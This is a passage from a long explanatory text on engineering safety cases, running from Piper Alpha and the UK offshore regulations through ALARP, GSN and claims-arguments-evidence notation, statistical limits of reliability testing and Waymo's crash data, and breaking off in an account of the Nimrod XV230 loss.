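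The chemical industry had no comparable system when an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough in 1974 and killed 28 workers. Two years later, a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. A European directive followed, and Britain implemented it through major-hazard regulations in 1984. Barrell (1992), who was head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the reports required under these regulations only had to give certain information. The main limitation was that chemical companies did not have to demonstrate that their safety arrangements were adequate. The regulations also did not apply offshore.

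### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, tried to restart a pump. They didn't know that somebody had removed a safety valve, according to an MP's account of Lord Cullen's findings (Hansard, December 1990). Gas leaked and exploded, and a series of fires destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 men.

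Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster and reported in November 1990. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised the report to Parliament that day (Hansard, 1990). The underlying causes were poor communication and weak management control at the operator, Occidental, whose senior managers "were too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained". Fewer of the men in the accommodation block might have died if someone had told them to get out any way they could. Occidental had received reports about the danger a large fire posed to the structure. In the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Cullen recalls that its managers had made no systematic assessment of the hazards and "had merely relied on a qualitative opinion".

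The government had inspected Piper Alpha regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted Occidental. Cullen thought the inspections did too little to examine how the company managed safety. He made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The most important was that each operator should formally assess its own installations and present the result to the regulator as a safety case. He also recommended that new regulations mainly set goals instead of prescribing measures, though he expected some detailed rules to remain.

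### What an operator submits, and who accepts it

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force in May 1993. The case for a fixed platform in operation must include the operator's name and address, scale diagrams of the installation, the maximum number of people on board, details of the plant for detecting and controlling fires and leaks, performance standards, and any remedial work still to do. It must also include a demonstration based on quantitative risk assessment, in which engineers calculate how often to expect each kind of accident and how many people it would harm. Separate schedules cover the design of a platform, mobile rigs, joint operations and abandonment. Once the case is in place, the operator must conform to it, so if it describes how the crew will test the fire pumps, the operator must ensure they are tested that way.

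HSE then decides whether to accept the case. A case manager makes a recommendation, and senior managers in the offshore division decide and notify the company and the workers' representatives. Under the 1992 regulations, acceptance means that HSE "is satisfied with the case for health and safety made out" in the document. Acceptance is therefore an attestation about the case, and the operator remains responsible for the platform. Barrell argued that the regulator could not sensibly require a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded.

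According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), companies submitted all 216 safety cases for existing installations by the November 1993 deadline. By March 1995 assessors had sent out 13 notes on matters that a company had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 on matters that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of notes of all kinds, about 10 percent led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest led to clarification or extra information. HSE suggests that companies may have changed more because they knew their cases would be probed than because of the probing itself, which is plausible but hard to measure.

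In the safety cases for thirteen installations, companies calculated that their planned improvements would cut expected deaths by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction, and HSE doubted that the regulations alone had caused it. Complying cost the industry roughly £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Of the 1,102 offshore workers surveyed, 72 percent felt more confident that someone was managing the risks, but almost a quarter thought that safety cases were HSE's instructions to companies.

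### As low as reasonably practicable

The operator must show that it has reduced the risks to people to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that this burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

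HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. For a case in between, suppose a new blast wall costs £3 million and would prevent deaths and injuries that economists value at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the wall, but under ALARP the operator probably has to build it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. HSE gives no fixed ratio, but says the acceptable disproportion grows with the initial risk.

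Most decisions do not involve this calculation. Where HSE recognises a good practice, it expects companies to follow it or to show that their alternative controls the risk at least as well. Companies go back to first principles only for complex or new technology, and even then ALARP does not mean zero risk or every conceivable precaution.

The test is under dispute again. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable, and that safety cases go back to being documents for the operator's own use. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports an assessment that, by September 2026, only ten had made significant progress and clarifications of how to define risk were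 over 90 days late.

### Goals against prescribed rules

A prescribed rule states the required measure, like the 70-metre stopping distance for the Alder 3. Its great advantage is that an outsider can check it. An inspector with a tape measure, a small company without a risk department and two competitors will all reach the same answer. A rule can also preserve the lesson of an old accident after everyone who remembers it has retired. A company cannot avoid a rule by arguing well, whereas a skilled author can make a weak safety case sound good. Managers of drilling companies told HSE's researchers that the offshore cases wasted their time, since the regulations were a response to a fire on a large production platform. One respondent complained of having to write separate cases for rigs of identical design.

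The first argument for setting goals instead of rules is that a rule's author has to foresee the design. Nobody writing rules for steel platforms in shallow water can anticipate a floating one, and a company that meets every rule may stop looking for hazards that the rules omit. Rules also tend to deal with one piece of equipment at a time. Barrell wanted the safety case to cover all the activities on a platform and how they affect one another, which matters when one crew starts a pump that another has taken apart. Writing the case also teaches the operator about its own installation. "The Safety Case Regulations forced us to go back to first principles", one manager told the researchers.

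Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for goal-setting regulation than people often suppose. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. Wakeham replied that the total number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60. If Dobson's figure is right, regulators in the North Sea had never really tried prescribed rules with proper enforcement. The two approaches also overlap far more than the debate implies, since HSE decides most ALARP questions by comparing a company's measures with recognised good practice, which is often in effect a rule that allows justified exceptions.

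Goals have a clear advantage, though, where the technology is new, because there is no good practice to copy. The safety case is then the only place where the company has to explain why its design is safe, and the regulator's decision depends on whether a reader can follow that explanation. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* reports that many early offshore cases failed to connect the hazards to the risk assessment and the improvements, partly because different people, including consultants, had written different sections. Criticism of safety cases as paperwork grew much sharper after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006.

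### Toulmin's model of argument

The notations for safety arguments owe much to Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), a work of philosophy. Toulmin objected that formal logic was a poor model of how people justify claims in practice, and proposed legal argument as a better one. In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and offers as data that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and statutes provide its backing. The speaker adds the qualifier "presumably" and admits a possible rebuttal, for instance that both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

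The same parts fit an engineering claim. The Larch 2, a hospital pump invented for this example, pushes morphine into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. If its motor runs away at full speed, a separate flow sensor should cut the power. Its maker, Larch Medical, wants to claim that a runaway adds at most 1 mg of morphine to the prescribed dose.

| Toulmin's term | For the pump |
|---|---|
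| Claim | A runaway motor adds at most 1 mg of morphine |
| Data | In 60 forced runaways, the slowest shut-off took 2.4 seconds |
| Warrant | At full speed the pump moves a third of a millilitre per second, and each millilitre holds 1 mg |
| Backing | Measurements of the motor's top speed and the bore of the syringe |
| Qualifier | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal | Unless the fault that starts the motor also disables the sensor |

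The arithmetic gives 2.4 × ⅓ = 0.8 ml, or 0.8 mg, so the claim holds with a little to spare. Without the warrant, a reader of the test report would have sixty durations in seconds and no way to convert them into a dose. The rebuttal is an early form of what assurance engineers now call a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

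Adelard, a London safety consultancy, turned this into a working notation with a separate node for each claim, argument and item of evidence. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield set out the approach in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998). An argument node normally joins a claim to its evidence. If the claim is too broad for any evidence to support directly, the node connects it to narrower claims, and the engineer repeats the process for each.

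Bishop and Bloomfield distinguished three kinds of argument. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a yes or no, as a proof does. A probabilistic argument produces a number, such as a failure rate. A qualitative argument relies on something only indirectly connected to the claim, such as the fact that programmers followed a coding standard. The distinction is useful to an assessor because how much trust a claim deserves may depend heavily on which kind of argument supports it. For the Larch 2, the argument node would hold the calculation that turns seconds into milligrams. Toulmin's qualifier and rebuttal have no node of their own, so the author has to write doubts into the text of the argument or leave them out.

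### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis there, *Arguing Safety* (1998), supplied a method for using it. GSN calls a claim a goal. It has more symbols than Adelard's notation, mostly for recording the conditions under which a claim is true:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
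| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a true-or-false sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goal breaks down into smaller goals |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition or a limit on scope |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author takes as true without support |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a goal or strategy is a reasonable choice |

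An arrow with a solid head means that one element supports another, and an arrow with a hollow head attaches a context, assumption or justification. A small diamond under a goal shows that the author has not developed it yet. Companies gradually adopted their own versions of GSN, and in November 2011 a group of users from industry and universities published the *GSN Community Standard*, which standardized the symbols and their meanings.

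Kelly's method has six steps. The author states the top goal, then defines the terms and scope it depends on. The author chooses a strategy for supporting the goal, records the basis for that strategy, and carries it out by writing smaller goals. The author repeats these steps for each smaller goal until there is evidence to point to. The table below shows how Larch Medical used the method for morphine overdoses. The last column is an addition because GSN has no symbol for a person's acceptance.

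| Element | Text | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | In the stated use, the Larch 2 is acceptably safe against morphine overdose | Ines Okafor, head of product safety |
| Context 1 | Adults on a general ward; morphine at 1 mg per ml | Ruth Adler, the hospital's chief pharmacist |
| Context 2 | "Acceptably safe" means that a runaway adds at most 1 mg and that nobody can set a rate above 5 ml per hour | Samuel Reyes, consultant anaesthetist |
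| Strategy 1 | Argue over each cause of overdose in the hazard log | Hanna Lind, independent assessor |
| Justification 1 | The log lists two causes that the pump can control, and nurses from two hospitals reviewed it | Hanna Lind |
| Goal 2 | A runaway motor adds at most 1 mg | Priya Nair, electronics lead |
| Assumption 1 | No single fault both starts the motor and disables the sensor | Priya Nair |
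| Solution 1 | Report 31: 60 forced runaways, slowest shut-off 2.4 seconds | Tom Weller, test manager |
| Solution 2 | Calculation 7: full speed moves ⅓ ml per second | Priya Nair |
| Goal 3 | The pump refuses every morphine rate above 5 ml per hour | Leo Marsh, software lead |
| Solution 3 | Report 32: the pump refused all 949 settings from 5.1 to 99.9 ml per hour | Tom Weller |

Goals 2 and 3 support Goal 1 through the strategy. Solutions 1 and 2 support Goal 2, and Solution 3 supports Goal 3. Okafor's acceptance of Goal 1 is the attestation for the whole argument, and the other rows are its stated basis. Weller can vouch for what happened in the tests, but has no reason to know whether 1 mg matters to a patient. Reyes does know that, and made the most consequential judgement in the table by agreeing to the definition of "acceptably safe". Under that definition, the pump is still acceptably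 safe if a doctor prescribes 2 ml per hour, a nurse types 4, and the patient gets double the dose.

Lind ought to worry about Assumption 1, because the designer of the circuit has accepted it without evidence and a fault in a shared power supply might make it false. An assessor could fairly ask Nair to turn it into a goal and support it with an analysis of the circuit. Context 1 imposes a duty on the hospital, much as a railway safety case imposes conditions on its users. If Adler's pharmacy switches to morphine at 10 mg per ml, a 2.4-second runaway will deliver 8 mg, even though every test report is still correct.

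GSN documents the breakdown of goals better than the final step to the evidence. The strategy explains why Goals 2 and 3 are the right ones, but only an arrow joins Report 32 to Goal 3, and the author doesn't have to explain why the report is sufficient. Adelard's notation would put an argument node there. Report 32 covers every above-limit setting the keypad allows, so it comes close to a proof for that version of the software. Report 31 covers only a sample of sixty, so it is less obvious why it would be sufficient.

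### Patterns, modules and the argument about confidence

Engineers who write many safety cases keep making the same argument. Kelly and John McDermid borrowed the idea of a pattern from software design, where programmers catalogue solutions to recurring problems. An argument pattern is a GSN diagram with placeholders in place of the specific details. Goal 1 becomes "{System} is acceptably safe in {use}". A single goal below the strategy, "{Hazard} is adequately controlled", has a dot on its arrow to show that the author must repeat it for every hazard in the log. Other symbols mark optional branches and choices between alternatives. The text with each pattern explains when it applies and how people misuse it. Kelly's catalogue includes a pattern for ALARP, and researchers have since written patterns for learned components.

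A pattern helps keep an author from forgetting a branch of the argument, and it lets an assessor who knows the pattern focus on what is unusual about a case. But a diagram copied from a catalogue looks complete even when the hazard log behind it is poor. For example, Larch Medical could fill in the hazard pattern perfectly without considering that a visitor might press the buttons.

No one company can write the whole safety argument for a large system. Kelly extended GSN around 2001 so that engineers could divide a case into modules, particularly for aircraft in which many functions share a computer. For each module, engineers publish the goals it supports and the context it assumes. An author who needs a claim that another module supports adds an "away goal" to the diagram, which repeats the claim and names that module. A separate contract records how the two modules fit together. If Larch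 Medical buys its syringes, the pump's case could cite the supplier's claim about their bore as an away goal, and someone at Larch would have to confirm that the supplier's context includes morphine and the pressure of this pump. When the supplier changes the plastic, the engineers can review that module and its contract without reviewing the argument about the keypad, provided that the change affects nothing the contract omits.

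By 2011 many diagrams had become hard to read because their writers attached every reservation about the evidence to the argument about the hazards. That year, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Richard Hawkins, Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed splitting the material into a safety argument, limited to what bears directly on the hazards and their control, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The writer connects the two by marking points on the arrows of the safety argument where evidence supports a goal, smaller goals support a larger one, or a context or assumption applies. For each point, the writer uses the confidence argument to identify what is missing or uncertain, called an assurance deficit, and to justify accepting whatever remains.

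The confidence argument for the arrow from Report 31 to Goal 2 would include the points that Weller's team calibrated the timer and that all 60 runs used a fully charged battery. The use of only full batteries is a deficit, because a weak battery might slow the sensor. Nair could order more runs on a low battery, or show from the circuit that the voltage makes no difference, and Lind would then decide whether to accept any remaining deficit. Lind would also need a reason to think that 60 runs are enough, because a pump with a fault that makes one in every hundred shut-offs too slow would still pass all 60 tests about 55 percent of the time.

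## How much testing it takes to support a claim of reliability

Larch Medical's 60 successful shut-offs were too few to expose a fault that makes one shut-off in a hundred too slow. Hanna Lind, the independent assessor, can calculate how many would be enough. A modest claim requires a practical number of tests. Demonstrating the failure rates that people expect of airliners and cars would take billions of hours or hundreds of millions of miles of testing, so whoever signs such a claim has to rely partly on something other than tests.

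### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose that each shut-off fails with probability p and that the tests do not affect one another. The pump passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Lind picks a small number α, the acceptable chance that a pump as bad as p passes every test by luck. The team then needs enough tests to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to α. Taking logarithms gives

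n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, which engineers call 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 299 runs, about five times as many as Larch Medical did. For p = 0.0001 it gives 29,956. When p is small, the result at this level of confidence is very close to 3/p. Raising the confidence to 99 percent for p = 0.0001 increases the number of tests only to about 46,000, whereas claiming a failure probability ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

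A flight-control computer works continuously, so its failures come at a rate λ per hour. The chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), and setting this equal to α gives

t = −ln(α) / λ

Airliner systems may have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and for that limit t is about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to accumulate that many hours. These figures apply only if no failures occur. If one does, the number of tests required rises from 30,000 to about 47,400, provided the engineers don't change the program.

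"95 percent confidence" means that a pump at or beyond the limit would have failed at least once in 95 percent or more of such test series. It does not mean that this pump has a 95 percent probability of being good. To calculate that probability, Lind would have to say how likely the pump was to be good before the tests began.

### Two papers from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and one chance in eleven of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of observation without failure.

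They did not think the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours was absurd. They estimated that a system meeting it would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that average to 114 years.

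Both papers also examined the obvious shortcuts, including fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again.

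Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions and a million inputs, and found many more shared failures than it predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Two pedestrian detectors probably share failures for the same reason, since a person half hidden by a van at dusk is hard for both to detect.

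According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing in safety validation at its strictest integrity level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. The operators knew this from running many copies, and that evidence isn't available to someone who has to sign off on a system before the first copy enters service.

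### 275 million miles

Driving requires less testing than flying because human drivers set a lower standard. In 2013 road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Putting that rate into the second formula, with miles in place of hours, gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The 275 million figure is the best-known result in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. At the time no developer had driven much more than 1.3 million miles autonomously.

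Even then, the developer could claim only that the cars were no more deadly than average human drivers. One death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent requires observing roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

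Engineers still argue about the calculation. In an exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini points out that it assumes the car and the pattern of driving do not change, but says its conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free mileage.

### What driverless fleets have shown since

The mileage that looked impossible in 2016 now exists. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. When Waymo announced the results on 24 September, it called the data "unequivocal". For some outcomes that is close to fair:

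| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes, against number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183, against 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80, against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3, against 58 |
| Death alone | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

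The last column is calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences, and the conclusions depend on it. The 95 percent interval around a count of three serious crashes runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the 58 expected from human drivers. Results for a single city can be much less certain. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none.

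Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference in deaths. At the 2013 national rate, one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 5.2 percent chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record of no deaths would narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Waymo's fleet was driving around four million miles a week and must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million early in July. But that figure applies only if there were no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

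The data are also thin for some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The differences were larger for injury crashes at intersections (15 against 404) and front-to-rear injury crashes (88 against 169).

Since Waymo has an interest in the answer, outside studies are valuable. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's police-reportable crashes with those of human drivers in *Rise of the machines*. Companies must report even trivial contacts by driverless cars, so the researchers read the incident descriptions and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's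 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

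The studies agree less well on individual cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the insurance institute's reductions as 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Waymo's injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90 percent. The studies measure different outcomes and use different benchmarks. Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. The adjustment is sensible, but the result for San Francisco seems to depend heavily on such choices.

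Two other objections are easier to check. The first is that the injury benchmark is adjusted upward because human drivers fail to report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent instead of 82. The second is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. This must lower Waymo's injury rate somewhat, but Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82 percent.

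The early estimates have also held up. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes, and that figure has hardly changed after 38 times as much driving. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of street. Waymo says this record doesn't establish whether a new release is safe enough. It decides that before release, through a safety case.

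### Giving credit for what engineers knew beforehand

Before a car reaches the road, its developers have simulated it, reviewed its design and perhaps verified a simple emergency-braking function separately. The figure of 275 million miles is calculated without this evidence. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor uses the evidence to set a prior probability that the car is good, then updates that probability with the test results.

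The full calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has such detailed beliefs, and when failures are rare, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood, Strigini and others therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, at first for systems such as nuclear protection software. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a given value. The method then finds the prior that gives the least favourable answer while still fitting that belief.

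Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended the method to systems that sometimes fail, and worked out the case of a car with no deaths so far. Its developers aim for a death rate ε, a hundred times lower than the human rate p. They are confident to degree θ, before any road tests, that they have achieved it. The least favourable prior then has only two possibilities. With probability θ the car only just meets the goal, and with probability 1 − θ it is a hair worse than a human driver, which is the kind of bad car that road tests take longest to expose. To reach confidence c that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the fleet must drive

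n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

miles without a death. The bracket compares two sets of odds. Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, and a prior of 90 percent already gives 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the results are:

| Confidence before road tests (θ) | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
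| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two results follow from the formula. A developer who thinks success is as likely as failure needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, while a sceptical one needs far more.

The last row shows the obvious objection to the method. Somebody who is 95 percent sure at the start needs no road tests, so the claim can rest entirely on the prior, which is an opinion. Littlewood and Strigini had already insisted in 1993 that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific foundation, and they offered a simple way to estimate how much confidence past success justifies. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight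 would justify the 90 percent. But success here means a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, and confirming that for a single earlier model by driving alone would take about 27.5 billion miles.

The prior therefore has to come from elsewhere. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest drawing it from simulation and, above all, from simple safety functions that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify these functions by conventional methods and check how many similar functions, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of faults. This is a better basis for a prior than general optimism about a neural network, but it supports the claim only for the dangers that the simple function can handle.

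The method is still an improvement on informal judgement. An assessor who accepts a car after 69 million miles must have relied on something besides the mileage, and the formula expresses that reliance as a number. An attestation could state the 90 percent figure as part of its basis, with the name of the person who chose it and their reasons. A second assessor who had only 50 percent confidence could then work out how much more driving to ask for. Under this method, if the developers claim only that they have 90 percent confidence in a certain rate, no amount of driving will justify claiming a better one.

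### Where learned components strain the assumptions

All these calculations are based on the assumptions that each test is drawn independently from the conditions of real use and that the system stays the same throughout. Engineers never meet these assumptions perfectly, even with ordinary software, and learned components make each of them harder to meet.

The first assumption is that the tests match operational use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody can calculate it for one environment from tests in another. For a learned component, even a small change in the input images can have the effect of a new environment. The usual remedy is to weight the test results by the operational profile, which lists the situations a system meets and how often it meets each one. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of real use and the component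 fails in it with probability pᵢ, the overall failure probability is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over all situations.

Suppose that Alder Motors tests a pedestrian detector on 11,100 encounters, mostly in daylight because those were easiest to film:

| Situation | Encounters tested | Missed | Miss rate | Share of real use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |
| Dry night | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
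| Wet night | 100 | 3 | 3% | 10% | 0.30% |

The raw result is 23 misses in 11,100, or 0.21 percent. Weighted by real use, the rate is 0.66 percent, about three times as high. Engineers can also use the table to decide where to test next. With only 100 encounters on wet nights, the true miss rate there could be as high as 7.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would add 0.76 percentage points to the overall rate by itself. Another 10,000 daylight pictures would barely help. A finer version of the model divides the possible pictures into thousands of small cells and estimates a weight and a failure probability for each, but the weights for rare cells are guesses.

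Waymo's published rates show how much the profile matters. Its overall injury benchmark of 3.77 is the average of five city benchmarks, weighted by the miles its cars drove in each. San Francisco's benchmark of 6.71 raises the average considerably. If the fleet had driven half its miles in Phoenix and half in Los Angeles, with each city's crash rates unchanged, the benchmark would have been 2.22 and Waymo's own rate 0.71. The reduction would then have been 68 percent instead of 82, even though the cars drove the same way. None of the five cities has much snow, so driving in snow has no weight in the data.

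The second assumption is that the tests are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but a pedestrian who stays in view for four seconds appears in 120 nearly identical frames. A detector that finds the person in one of them will probably find the person in most of the others. If each encounter counts as one test, the 30,000 frames are only 250 tests. They support a miss rate of about one in 84, compared with the one in 10,000 that the first formula gives for 30,000 independent tests. Even 250 is too high a count if the same few people walk past all day in the same light.

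*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be related in this way. Surprisingly, it finds that a record with some failures can eventually justify near-complete confidence. This is probably because an unbroken run of successes might be the same test repeated, whereas a failure among many successes shows that the tests differ. A few failures still increase the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further.

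The third assumption is that the system stays the same. Statistically, a retrained detector is a new system. Zhao and colleagues treat thorough retraining as changing a component's failure rate, and they use evidence from the old version only to the extent that the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new rates are related. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

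Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, and says that dividing them would leave too few for each comparison. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but it gives weaker support for the next release. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks. Each version then drives 32 million miles. If nobody dies, the formula supports a claim of at most about one death per 11 million miles, still more than eight times the human rate. Injuries are frequent enough for a useful check, since at Waymo's benchmark rate human drivers would cause about 120 injury crashes over the same distance.

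Developers sometimes point to a trend across versions instead, usually a fall in how often a human test driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's data and found them useful for planning tests, but argue against using them to claim safety. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and react less well when it fails, so takeovers can become rarer without the car becoming safer.

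A simple run-time monitor, separate from the learned component, may reduce the problem. If the monitor catches most dangerous mistakes and doesn't change between versions, the failure rate of the whole car might stay roughly constant while engineers retrain the detector. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a retrained detector makes different mistakes, and the monitor may be worse at catching the new ones.

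## Signed safety claims that failed, and the repairs proposed since 2006

Calculations of confidence in a safety claim are unreliable unless people examine the evidence carefully. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British military aircraft although three organisations had accepted its safety case. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after company engineers and the US regulator had approved the model's flight-control software. These accidents raise the questions of how signatories can come to believe a false claim and what would have prevented that.

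### Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force had flown Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft since 1969. On 2 September 2006, the crew of one Nimrod, XV230, refuelled in the air over Afghanistan, then received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot-air duct at about 400 °C, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression that the crew could not reach.

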